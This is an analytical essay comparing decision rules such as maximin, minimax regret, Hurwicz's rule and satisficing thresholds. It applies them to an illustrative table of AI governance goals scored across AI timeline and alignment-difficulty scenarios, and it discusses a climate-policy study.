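### Does catastrophic AI risk qualify?

Reliable probabilities are scarce. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for choosing. But he thinks completely unbounded uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can often at least place a probability within a range. Planners can apply maximin to that range of probabilities instead of to the cells.

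The planner's reason for pessimism also matters. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes planners who can't assign sharp probabilities, and so act as if they were unfavourable, from those who think worse scenarios deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. As forecasts improve, a planner who is pessimistic only because probabilities are lacking should become less cautious, but one who gives bad outcomes extra weight has no such reason to change.

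The condition about gains is the hardest to accept for AI. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary benefits to health, safety and income. Even if survival is the main concern, the futures in which humanity survives may differ greatly in value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* says that AGI's arrival could lock in a particular distribution of power or set of values. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) rejects the assumption that nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. If the paper is right, a planner who has secured survival still has much to gain or lose.

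The condition is also so strong that, when it holds fully, the planner doesn't need maximin. If the planner doesn't care about anything above disclosure's guaranteed 40, every higher score can be lowered to 40. Disclosure then scores 40 everywhere, security scores 40, 38, 40 and 40, and halt and licensing each fall below 40 in two cells. Disclosure now dominates all three, so the planner can choose it without considering probabilities. In any table, if nothing above the maximin guarantee has value, no other option can beat the maximin choice in any cell. Harsanyi's claim is right in this extreme case, since expected value can't rank anything above that choice either. Maximin makes a difference only when the planner does care about gains above the guarantee, which is when it is hardest to defend.

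Human extinction is clearly an outcome that people can hardly accept. But Rawls's argument also requires an option that avoids such outcomes, and it is not obvious that any AI policy does. In the four-cell table, security's worst score is nearly as good as disclosure's, so switching to disclosure would not avert a disaster. In the fifth cell, every goal, including the winner, is close to useless.

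Climate policy faces the same difficulty. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, argue that Rawls could stipulate one chooser and two well-defined options because he was describing a thought experiment, but real governments can't. A state with ambitious climate policies may push polluting industries abroad, or lose an election to a party that abandons the policies. A halt to AI development could fail in similar ways if developers moved to countries outside the agreement or voters turned against the halt. The planner therefore has to compare the bad cases under the "safe" option with the bad cases it was supposed to prevent.

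Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic would exclude far-fetched cells. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle, who disagree on much else, seem to accept some such requirement. But Sunstein notes that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic means assigning it a probability, at least roughly. Maximin was meant to work without probabilities, yet applying it now requires one to decide which cells to include. In the example, the choice between disclosure and halt depends on that decision.

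The cut-off can differ between threats. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) proposes that the more disastrous an AI failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A small chance of extinction would then still count even where an equally small chance of a lesser harm could be ignored. This is a sensible precaution, but it weighs probability against severity much as expected value does.

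Whether a threat is realistic also depends on how much the planner is deciding at once. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh considers a precautionary principle that applies only when serious harm is likely enough. Releasing one slightly more advanced AI system adds very little to the chance of catastrophe, so the principle permits it and may even require it, given the benefits. The same principle would probably support caution about all the releases taken together, and it doesn't specify whether to judge releases individually or as a group.

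Choices about catastrophic AI risk only partly meet Rawls's conditions. Probabilities are unreliable and some outcomes are unacceptable, but the gains matter and no option is clearly safe. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a generally terrible idea for regulation, though attractive in a few kinds of case. In a later paper, he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than another, and how much the planner loses by avoiding it. Planners can often answer these questions roughly without probabilities. Choosing disclosure over security improves the worst score by 2 points and loses 10 to 15 elsewhere, which looks like a bad trade. Choosing disclosure over licensing raises the worst score from 15 to 40 but gives up 45 and 35 points in the long-timeline cells, which some planners would reasonably accept.

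### Hurwicz's compromise

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule in the early 1950s that also counts the best cell. The planner chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and gives each goal a value of

α × lowest score + (1 − α) × highest score.

Setting α to 1 gives maximin, and setting it to 0 judges each goal by its best cell alone. For the four original cells, the scores are 95 − 80α for licensing, 80 − 60α for halt, 65 − 27α for security and 50 − 10α for disclosure. Halt never scores highest. Licensing does when α is below about 0.57, security does from there to about 0.88, and disclosure does above that, so a planner has to be very pessimistic to choose disclosure.

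α is the weight on each goal's worst cell, which isn't the same for every goal. For licensing, security and disclosure, the worst cell is short timelines with harder alignment, while for halt it is long timelines with easier alignment. α therefore can't be read as the probability of one scenario, and the comparison doesn't use a single set of probabilities for all the goals.

The rule also ignores every cell between the best and the worst. This can be defended if the planner knows nothing about which cell is true. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, set out to characterise choice under complete ignorance. One natural requirement is that splitting a cell into two identical ones shouldn't change the decision. Equal weighting fails this requirement: if the analyst divides short timelines with easier alignment into two cells with the same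 scores, licensing's average falls from 56.25 to 52 and security's rises from 54.5 to 55.6, so security overtakes licensing. The split doesn't affect Hurwicz's rule or maximin, because the best and worst scores stay the same.

Adding a cell with new scores, however, can change which goal wins. With impossible alignment added, licensing wins under Hurwicz's rule until α reaches about 0.94, and halt wins above that. Security and disclosure, which had the best worst-case scores in the original table, do not win at any α.

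Another compromise sets a minimum without maximising it. Sunstein describes experiments on dividing up goods in which most people wanted to maximise the average, provided that nobody fell below a decent floor. A planner could likewise choose the goal with the highest average among those with no cell below a floor. With equal weights on the original four cells and a floor of 30, licensing and halt fail, and security has a higher average than disclosure, 54.5 to 45. Raising the floor to 39 leaves only disclosure.

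## Minimax regret: limiting how far a choice can fall short

Minimax regret compares a goal's score with the best score any goal could have achieved in the same cell, whereas maximin and a fixed floor consider only the score itself. A score of 40 is poor if another goal would have scored 80 there, but it is as good as possible if no goal would have scored higher.

In the notation used for maximin, the regret of option c in state s is

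(max over d of w(d, s)) − w(c, s)

where d ranges over every option on the list. The planner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Each entry in the regret table is the best score in its column minus the goal's own score in that column. The best scores in the four columns are, in order, 60 for security, 80 for halt, and 95 and 80 for licensing. Security's regrets, for example, are 60 − 60 = 0, 80 − 38 = 42, 95 − 65 = 30 and 80 − 55 = 25.

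| Goal | Short, easier | Short, harder | Long, easier | Long, harder | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0 | 42 | 30 | 25 | 42 |
| Disclosure | 15 | 40 | 45 | 35 | 45 |
| Licensing | 25 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Halt | 35 | 0 | 75 | 10 | 75 |

Security ranks first under minimax regret, 3 points ahead of disclosure. Licensing ranked first under expected value with equal weights, and disclosure ranked first under maximin, so the three rules lead to different goals from the same scores.

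Minimax regret differs from expected value only because it uses the *largest* regret. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that minimising average regret gives the same choice as maximising expected value, whatever probabilities are used. With equal weights, licensing has the lowest average regret, at 22.5.

### Savage's alternative to maximin

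The rule comes from Leonard Savage, whose axioms also support expected value. According to Dominitz and Manski, he suggested it in a 1951 review of Wald's work because he thought considering only the worst states was too pessimistic. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), Savage calls regret "loss" because he thought "regret" was too emotional a word and might wrongly suggest that people always find out what they missed.

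The cell where alignment is impossible shows the advantage of minimax regret over maximin. Every goal scored between 1 and 3 there, and those small differences determined which goal maximin chose. No goal's regret in that cell is more than 2, so including it doesn't change any goal's largest regret, and security still wins. The cell would affect the choice only if some goal scored much higher there.

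Savage discusses a similar case from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann. Someone watches a coin land many times, then states a probability of heads for the next toss. The fine is the square of the gap between that probability and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Under maximin, the best answer is one half, even after a thousand heads in a row, because the worst case is a fair coin. The average fine for a fair coin is at least a quarter whatever the person says, and saying one half guarantees a fine of exactly a quarter for any coin. But even someone who knew the coin was fair would pay that much. Regret excludes the unavoidable part of the fine, so the best answer under minimax regret depends on the earlier tosses.

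Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random tables with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. Choosing the option with the lowest worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, while minimax regret gave 0.329. The gain is modest, and real policy tables may differ from random ones.

A planner can also repair maximin directly. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that if payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, ignoring those states is consistent with a standard set of axioms for maximin. That would let the planner drop the impossible cell. But it wouldn't help if one goal scored 30 there and the rest scored 3, because the scores there would then overlap with those in other cells.

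### Distance from the best choice

Charles Manski, who prefers minimax regret to maximin, argues that a goal's largest regret is useful to know because it is the furthest the goal can fall short of the best available choice in any state. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he says it measures how much not knowing the true state can damage a decision. A goal with a small maximum regret is nearly optimal in every state. Maximin offers no such assurance, since an option can have the highest worst-case score and still be far from the best choice in most states. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) notes that the two rules agree only in special cases, mainly when the best achievable result is the same in every state.

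This argument is strongest when some option has a small maximum regret. No option does in the example. Security has the smallest, but it can still fall 42 points short on a 100-point scale, so it would be wrong to call it "nearly optimal everywhere".

The rule can also sacrifice a lot to reduce the worst shortfall slightly. Savage gives an example from the statistician Herman Rubin about estimating a proportion from a sample. With about 100,000 observations, the minimax estimate reduces the largest expected squared error by about 0.6% compared with using the sample proportion. But it does worse whenever the true proportion is more than about 0.04 from one half. Savage concluded that the rule was at best a rule of thumb. In a 1971 preface, he listed minimax rules among the statistical methods he considered ill-founded.

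### How an extra option changes the winner

Suppose someone proposes a fifth goal, an immediate moratorium on training more capable AI models. Its invented scores, in the table's order, are 10, 85, 10 and 20. The best score under short timelines with harder alignment rises from 80 to 85, which adds 5 to every other goal's regret in that scenario.

The moratorium's regrets are 50, 0, 85 and 60, so it has the highest maximum regret on the list. But adding it raises the regrets of both security and disclosure by 5 in the scenario where its own regret is 0. Security's largest regret was in that scenario, so its maximum rises from 42 to 47. Disclosure's regret there rises from 40 to 45, but its maximum stays at 45 because it already had that much regret under long timelines with easier alignment. Disclosure now has the lowest maximum regret, 2 points below security's, although neither policy's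 scores have changed.

Removing a goal can have an even larger effect. If the planner deletes halt from the original list, the best score under short timelines with harder alignment falls from 80 to 40. Licensing's regret there drops from 65 to 25, and licensing becomes the minimax regret choice.

| Goals on the list | Disclosure | Halt | Licensing | Security | Moratorium | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
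| Without halt | 45 | – | 25 | 30 | – | Licensing |
| Original four | 45 | 75 | 65 | 42 | – | Security |
| With moratorium | 45 | 75 | 70 | 47 | 85 | Disclosure |

This is menu dependence, in which adding or removing a third goal changes the ranking of the other two. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because each goal's lowest score is the same whatever else is on the list.

Removing halt also shows a drawback of the feature that made regret attractive. A cell where no goal helps has little influence on the choice, but a planner can create such a cell by leaving out the one goal that would have helped. Without halt, licensing still scores only 15 in that cell, but it looks acceptable because no other goal left on the list scores above 40.

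Disclosure wins when all five goals are compared together but loses to each of the other four in a pairwise comparison. Even the moratorium beats it, with a largest regret of 40 against disclosure's 45. Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose that, across three cells, the first goal scores 0, 10 and 30, the second scores 30, 0 and 10, and the third scores 10, 30 and 0. The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each time with a largest regret of 20 against 30.

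A new option can change how the others rank only if it is strictly the best in at least one cell. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls this property independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that it rules out the decoy effect, where adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. The moratorium can affect the result only because it is the best goal in one cell, and disclosure would overtake security only if the moratorium scored above 83 there.

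The problem is much worse when scores have no limit. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option outperforming all others in some scenario can win if someone adds a suitable rival. For example, halt would win if the moratorium scored 120 under short timelines with harder alignment. On a scale capped at 100, no added option can make halt or licensing beat security, because security's largest regret cannot exceed 62.

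Splitting effort also makes the rule less erratic. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) reports Manski's proof that with two options, either of which could be better, minimax regret always divides effort between them. In the original table, the best mixed plan is about 54% licensing and 46% halt, and its largest regret is about 35. Adding the moratorium only shifts the plan to half licensing and half halt. As with the mixed plans under maximin, this assumes that half the effort does half the good.

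### Chernoff's objection

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff called menu dependence a very serious objection to minimax regret. He felt that an undesirable option "should not have an influence on the choice among the remaining strategies". The moratorium is a clear example because it ranks last under the rule, yet including it determines which goal ranks first.

Manski objects that Chernoff gave no argument beyond this feeling. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that consistency requirements can't settle such questions unless we also consider the context of the decision. Manski himself replies that menu dependence matters only if it harms welfare, and that it never leads the planner to choose a dominated option when only one option minimizes maximum regret.

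This is correct but less reassuring than it seems. No single goal dominates disclosure, but disclosure does not have the highest expected value under any probabilities. Adding the moratorium makes minimax regret choose disclosure anyway.

A better reply is that the list of options should matter to someone who will be judged against the alternatives. Suppose a minister chooses security, and timelines turn out to be short and alignment harder. An inquiry will ask why the government didn't pursue a halt, which would have done 42 points more good. If a moratorium was also on offer, the minister will have to explain a gap of 47 points instead.

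However, this reason applies mainly to the minister. The public gets 38 points of benefit from security whether or not anyone proposed a moratorium. An official who switches to disclosure to reduce the gap makes the same poor trade as a maximin planner, gaining 2 points in that cell and losing more in each of the others. I think Chernoff's objection still stands for a planner who cares only about outcomes.

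Menu dependence is also a practical problem, because people can exploit it. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to decide each year which network reinforcements to start. Anderson and Zachary warn that when a planner chooses among projects from several firms, a firm could add an artificial option to change the result. A group that wanted disclosure could likewise try to shift the choice by campaigning for a moratorium it never expected to get.

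Anderson and Zachary prove that, under mild conditions, a regret-based rule can avoid menu dependence only if it is equivalent to expected value under some set of probabilities. They suggest that comparing each option with the median result in a scenario, rather than the best, would make manipulation harder. In the example, security then wins with all three lists. But the planner no longer measures how far each option falls short of the best choice, which was Manski's main reason for using regret.

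### Policies that are politically out of reach

Since the list matters, the planner needs a reason for what goes on it. Dominitz and Manski describe the choice set as the feasible actions, fixed before the decision. They also discuss "consideration sets", the smaller lists that people examine, and think it is unintelligent to ignore an option that one could recognise and evaluate at no cost.

Political feasibility is rarely all or nothing. A moratorium might have a 5% chance of passing this year and a much better chance after a serious accident. The scores in the example already include the chance of failure, so the planner doesn't need a separate feasibility cut-off. If a moratorium would be worth 100 when timelines are short and alignment is harder, but has a 10% chance of passing, its score there is about 10. It is then not the best goal in any cell, so including it doesn't change the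 result.

A planner who gives a policy a score of 85 is therefore making a strong claim about politics as well as about AI, and should check that claim before letting it change which policy wins. If the planner scored policies only by how valuable their success would be, policies with almost no chance of passing could set the standard for all the others.

The right list of options also depends on who is choosing. A coalition of large countries might be able to build the capacity for a halt, while a small ministry acting alone could not. The ministry can reasonably leave halt out, but it should not present licensing as the minimax regret choice for the coalition. An option also shouldn't be left out just because it is unpopular today. If a warning event would make it possible, its score should be higher in the cells where such an event is likely.

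### Are all shortfalls equally bad?

Regret depends only on the gap between two scores, so falling from 95 to 50 and falling from 45 to 0 both count as 45 points. Treating them alike seems badly wrong if the first means missing out on a very good future and the second means losing everything.

Part of the answer is that a score should already reflect how much an outcome matters. If losing 45 points near the bottom of the scale is worse than losing 45 near the top, the scores are wrong, and expected value calculations that use them will be wrong too. Savage noted that some objections to the rule are objections to the idea of utility, and this one is partly about how the planner has measured utility.

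But the result depends heavily on the numbers used. A point might count for more when alignment is harder, because survival is at stake. If it counts for more than 1.07 times as much as a point when alignment is easier, disclosure ranks above security. Above 1.875 times, halt ranks first. At a ratio of 2, the largest regrets are 75 for halt, 80 for disclosure, 84 for security and 130 for licensing. Many people worried about extinction would put the ratio far above 2.

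A planner who uses regret instead of probabilities therefore still has to judge how bad a catastrophe would be. A planner who wants a guaranteed minimum, whatever the gains elsewhere, needs a separate floor. A planner could also set a limit on regret and count the cells where each goal stays within it, which is a kind of threshold rule.

### Regret across 100 climate models

Climate researchers have applied the rule on a much larger scale. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of how the economy and climate interact by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming.

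For each model, the researchers calculated the path of emission cuts that would be best if that model were correct. They then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models and chose the path with the smallest maximum regret. Within each model, they averaged over uncertain quantities with known probability distributions. They used regret only for the choice between models, where they had no agreed probabilities.

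The winning path reaches zero net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidates get there later, and 30% not until after 2100. Peak warming under the winning path averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations of path and model, the average is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C. A separate policy, calculated by giving every model equal probability, reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the winning path.

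The rule favoured fast cuts because emitting too much carbon caused more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The worst cases came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, especially when combined with high emissions. In those models, a path designed for mild damage leads to much larger losses than a path designed for severe damage does when the damage turns out to be mild.

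Rennels and colleagues also tried minimising average regret, and the resulting path again reaches zero emissions in 2050. They take this as a sign that the result doesn't depend much on the form of regret. But average regret across equally weighted models ranks the candidates exactly as average welfare does, so the decision rule can't explain the thirty-year gap between this path and the equal-probability policy. The gap probably arises because the candidates included only paths designed for a single model, which excluded the equal-probability policy. That policy would have had the lowest average regret if included. The study doesn't report its maximum regret.

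The study partly avoids Chernoff's problem because its list already includes the best path for each model. Adding a compromise path could therefore produce a new winner but couldn't reorder the others. This holds only within the study's limits on feasible cuts, including a cap on how quickly annual emissions can fall. If faster cuts were possible, the best result in the severe models might improve, which would increase the regret of slower paths.

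The researchers also addressed part of the objection about unequal shortfalls by measuring welfare as the logarithm of consumption, so that a given loss counts for more when people are poorer. A higher discount rate, which gives less weight to the future, generally made the candidate paths less strict, but the winning path still cut emissions quickly.

The two cost models are probably the weakest part of the analysis. They differ only in when it becomes possible to remove more carbon dioxide than people emit, and the researchers acknowledge that this covers little of the uncertainty. Adding models in which fast cuts are extremely expensive would increase the regret from cutting too fast, and could make a slower path the minimax regret choice.

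## Satisficing thresholds: counting the cells where a goal is good enough

A planner who uses a satisficing threshold counts the cells where each goal is good enough and ignores how far each score is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 50, a score of 95 counts the same as a score of 50, and 15 counts the same as 49.

### Simon's house seller

Satisficing comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon, who doubted that people could do the calculations that economic theory required. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a way of choosing that needs only two grades of outcome, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. One of its examples is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable and anything above it satisfactory. The seller would do better with $25,000 than with $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller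 may have to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. The seller therefore takes the first satisfactory offer.

This can save a lot of work. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line of play instead of the best one. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences, but he had to examine fewer than 100.

Simon's rule required every possible outcome of an option to be satisfactory. In the example, only disclosure meets this requirement at a threshold of 40, and no goal meets it at 50. When no option qualifies, Simon wrote, people can lower the standard or look for more options. He saw people look for more options when he gave students and friends a business problem in which one choice could bring large profits or ruin. They were reluctant to choose from the list and tried to invent safer alternatives.

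Looking for more options, such as mixed plans, also works here if a goal's benefits scale with the effort put into it. The best mixed plan under maximin, five parts security to two parts halt, scores at least 50 in every cell.

Robust satisficing is less strict than Simon's rule. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose asking what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. A goal can be chosen under this rule even if it isn't good enough in some cells.

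The seller also saves effort by not waiting for later offers, but a planner with a finished table has already scored every goal, so ignoring the difference between 50 and 95 saves almost nothing. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that Simon's reasons for stopping a search early can't justify a rule for choosing among options already in view. His reasons may still apply when a team is deciding whether to look for a fifth goal, but using a threshold in the final choice needs a separate defence.

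### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making around 2000. It uses computer simulations to test strategies in many more futures than a scenario matrix can hold. David Robalino and Robert Lempert used it in 2000 to study whether governments should supplement a carbon tax with subsidies for cleaner technology.

The analysts first list the options and uncertainties and build a model that connects them to results. Robalino and Lempert simulated a varied population of energy users whose choices affected the economy and one another's later choices. They compared a tax, a subsidy and both together.

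The next step is to test every option in a large set of futures. The evidence left many of the model's inputs uncertain, so Robalino and Lempert used a search program to pick 1,611 combinations of plausible values to represent the full range.

The analysts then look for the conditions that separate good results from bad ones. Robalino and Lempert narrowed the inputs to the five that mattered most and calculated each option's regret. They found that the combination could beat the tax alone if users had varied preferences and either the technologies benefited greatly from being produced at scale or users could learn about them by adopting them.

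Finally, the analysts search for futures in which an apparently robust strategy fails. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by RAND's Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, describes using a computer for this search. People can then suggest better strategies, or surprises that the model left out, and the analysis starts again. Robalino and Lempert searched the inputs they had set aside and found no plausible counterexample to their result.

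This process supports claims about a large, well-chosen sample of futures, but RAND acknowledges that it can't prove one strategy beats another in every possible future. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the method "does not determine the best strategy" and instead reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs. But Lempert has also called robustness and satisficing particularly appropriate criteria for deep uncertainty, a recommendation that Mogensen and Thorstad examine.

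A planner can adopt most of Robust Decision Making and still reject satisficing, because the search for scenarios where a goal scores poorly is also useful under other criteria. For example, a planner who uses expected value or maximin still benefits from learning that licensing scores only 15 when timelines are short and alignment is harder.

### Moving the threshold

The table below gives the number of cells in which each goal passes, for three thresholds on the score and two limits on regret.

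| Standard | Disclosure | Halt | Licensing | Security | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 40 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Disclosure |
| Score of at least 50 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Security |
| Score of at least 75 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Licensing |
| Regret of at most 25 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Licensing |
| Regret of at most 42 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Security |

Disclosure wins at a threshold of 40, but it wins alone only above 38 and up to 40. At 38, security also passes in every scenario, and just above 40 the two tie. Security wins alone above 45 and up to 55, and licensing wins alone above 70 and up to 95. At all other thresholds, either several goals tie or none passes, so halt never wins alone.

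A high threshold makes the rule risky because it ignores how far a score falls below the threshold. At 75, licensing wins by meeting the threshold in two cells, even though it scores 15 under short timelines with harder alignment. Its count would be the same if that score were 0 or 74. The highest threshold that any single goal can meet in every cell is 40, so at 40 the rule agrees with maximin. At 95, it picks the goal with the highest score anywhere in the table.

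Researchers who use Robust Decision Making commonly measure performance by regret. A strategy is then robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on what counts as small. In the example, raising the regret limit from 25 to 42 changes the winner from licensing to security. At a limit of 40, all the goals tie because each passes in three cells.

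### A vote among probabilities

Robust satisficing resembles an older rule, the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. A planner using Starr's rule considers every way of assigning probabilities to the cells, weights them equally, and chooses the option with the highest expected value under the largest share of them. Starr thought this was better than giving every cell the same probability, because the result wouldn't depend on a single assignment.

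Planners can apply a satisficing threshold to the same assignments by choosing the option whose expected value meets the threshold under the largest share of them, whether or not it is the best option. In the example, the two rules lead to different choices when the threshold is 50.

| Goal | Share of assignments where it has the highest expected value | Share where its expected value is at least 50 |
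|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 48% | 65% |
| Halt | 28% | 46% |
| Security | 24% | 83% |
| Disclosure | 0% | 0% |

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two rules to voting systems, with each assignment of probabilities as a voter. Starr's rule resembles plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter can support every acceptable option.

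A well-known weakness of plurality voting is that similar options can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combination wins if it appears on the ballot once. But if the ballot contains two versions of it and its supporters divide evenly between them, each version gets 30% and the tax wins.

The same thing can happen in the table. Suppose the planner lists two slightly different versions of licensing, each of which is best under half of the assignments that favoured the original. Each version then gets about 24%, and halt wins with 28%, even though the planner has learned nothing new about halt or about AI.

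This problem is worse for policies than for elections, because a planner can split any policy into any number of versions. Approval voting mostly avoids it, because an assignment that makes one version of licensing good enough will usually make the other good enough too. Security would keep its 83% and still win.

However, approval voting has this advantage only if the standard for approval stays fixed. If the standard is a score of at least 50, adding a losing option can't change which of the other goals wins, because a goal's score doesn't depend on what else is on the list. A limit on regret brings back menu dependence. With a limit of 42, adding the moratorium from the discussion of minimax regret raises security's largest regret to 47, so security passes in only three cells and ties with licensing and halt.

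For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed threshold, contrary to common practice in Robust Decision Making. They quote Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who defend regret because decision makers want strategies that won't later look foolish compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad accept this as a consideration but think protection from spoilers should count for much more.

They also argue that catastrophe calls for a fixed threshold. Runaway warming that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. Likewise, no goal does much good in the cell where alignment is impossible, but all four would pass under a regret limit of 25. A planner who called every goal "good enough" in that cell would badly mislead readers.

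The scores in the table measure improvement over doing nothing, so a fixed threshold on them would correctly record four failures but wouldn't show whether a catastrophe happens. For that, the planner has to score overall outcomes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that inaction leaves the world at 50 when alignment is easier and at 0 when it is harder. With a threshold of 50 on the overall outcome, halt passes in all four original cells, licensing and security in three, and disclosure in two. Halt now wins alone, which it never did when the threshold applied to improvements.

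The comparison with voting isn't enough to justify satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that approval voting could be better than plurality voting and still be worse than a third system that needs no threshold. Supporters of approval voting say it is more likely than plurality voting to elect a candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head, but in the example Starr's rule chooses the goal that does this, licensing, while the threshold of 50 chooses security. Licensing has a higher expected value than security under 55% of the assignments, than halt under 65%, and than disclosure under 78%. One example can't refute a claim about what usually happens, but a planner who cares about majorities among the assignments has no clear reason to use a threshold.

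### Does counting cells bring probabilities back?

Many people turn to thresholds because they don't think the evidence supports any particular probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad's main challenge is that a threshold rule may depend on probabilities anyway, including when a planner counts cells.

1. Counting the cells where a goal passes gives the same ranking as scoring each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, giving every cell a probability of 0.25, and maximising expected value.
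2. Exactly one cell will turn out to be the real one, so shares of the cells have the same structure as probabilities.
3. A planner who prefers three passes to two, whichever cells they are in, is therefore treating the cells as equally likely.
4. Equal probabilities are as specific as any others, and the planner adopted the rule because the evidence didn't support specific probabilities.
5. The rule therefore relies on what it was supposed to avoid.

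The equivalence with expected value is arithmetic. At a threshold of 50, security passes in three of the four cells, so its expected value on the pass-or-fail scale is 0.75. Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta, whose 1972 paper is a standard source for robustness in operations research, noted the same equivalence for their own measure. It is also hard to deny that exactly one cell will be real, since timelines will be either within ten years or longer, and alignment either easier or harder.

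One reply is to count probability assignments instead of cells. If no single assignment is correct, as James Joyce's view implies, a share of the assignments isn't a probability. This may defend the version of the rule that applies to expected values, but it doesn't help a planner who counts cells, because one of the cells is correct.

Supporters of Robust Decision Making may also find this reply awkward. They often describe the probabilities as *unknown*, which suggests that a correct assignment exists but nobody knows it. If so, Savage's argument applies, and a planner who counts all the assignments equally should average them, which gives each of the four cells a probability of 0.25. Starr's rule was meant to improve on equal probabilities, but on this reading the planner is still committed to them.

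A better reply is to compare which cells each goal passes in, not just how many. If one goal passes everywhere another does and in at least one more cell, it has the better record whatever the probabilities are. At a threshold of 40, disclosure passes in every cell, so no probabilities are needed. At 50, security passes in both cells where licensing passes, and also under short timelines with easier alignment. Security also passes in the only cell where disclosure does, so it has a better record than either.

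This reply doesn't cover halt. At a threshold of 50, halt passes under short timelines with harder alignment, where security fails, and both pass under long timelines with harder alignment. Choosing security over halt therefore means judging that easier alignment, on either timeline, is more likely than short timelines with harder alignment. At 75, choosing licensing over halt means judging that long timelines are more likely than short timelines with harder alignment. Counting cells leaves these judgments unstated, but they are less demanding than a full set of probabilities, and a planner could defend them without claiming that all four cells are equally likely.

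The planner could also accept equal probabilities openly and defend only the pass-or-fail scale. But licensing then beats security by 1.75 points in expected value on the original scores, so the planner has to explain why it is better to discard the sizes of the scores. One reason is that large scores may be unreliable. If licensing's 95 should really be 75, its expected value falls by 5 points and security overtakes it, while the number of passes at a threshold of 50 stays the same. But small errors matter more near the threshold. With a threshold of 40, security fails in one cell by only 2 points. The defence works best when the scores are far from the threshold, which the planner can check.

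A last reply is that counting cells is a rule of thumb. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* asks how we should understand methods like Robust Decision Making. They could be new criteria for what makes a decision right, or they could be practical shortcuts. If they are shortcuts, people can give cells equal weight without believing that they are equally likely. Psychologists have studied a similar shortcut called tallying, in which a person compares two options by counting the points on which each does better, ignoring how important each point is.

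A shortcut needs evidence that it works, though. Mogensen and Thorstad note that long-term policies take too long to have a track record, and that existing studies of Robust Decision Making look at how people use and perceive its tools. The method might have psychological advantages, but they think there is little evidence in general about which procedures succeed over such long periods. This reply is therefore more convincing for decisions that planners make often and can check within a few years than for a policy on superhuman AI.

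The objection succeeds against anyone who calls a goal robust because it passes in most cells and claims to have made no judgment about likelihood. A planner can avoid it by reporting where each goal passes and fails, and then saying in which cells they would accept failure.

### Thresholds and dominated goals

The philosopher Michael Slote defended a different kind of satisficing. He argued that people may sometimes choose an outcome that is good enough even when they know they could have a better one without giving anything up. In the 2020 version of their paper, Mogensen and Thorstad mention his example of a dying man in a fairy tale who gets one wish. The man wishes for his family to be comfortably well off, though he would prefer them to be richer and could have wished for that.

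That would be a serious fault in a policy rule, even if it seems harmless in a fairy tale. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a climate policy that keeps emissions and costs satisfactory in enough futures, although another policy would reduce emissions or costs further in every future. If a rule requires only satisfactory results in enough futures, a government could follow it and choose the worse policy.

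The counting rule can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the planner adds a weaker version of disclosure that scores 40 in every cell. With a threshold of 40, it passes everywhere and ties with the original, even though the original scores higher in three cells and the same in the fourth. A dominated goal can never win alone, because the goal that dominates it passes in at least the same cells. But it can tie for first, and the rule then allows the planner to choose it.

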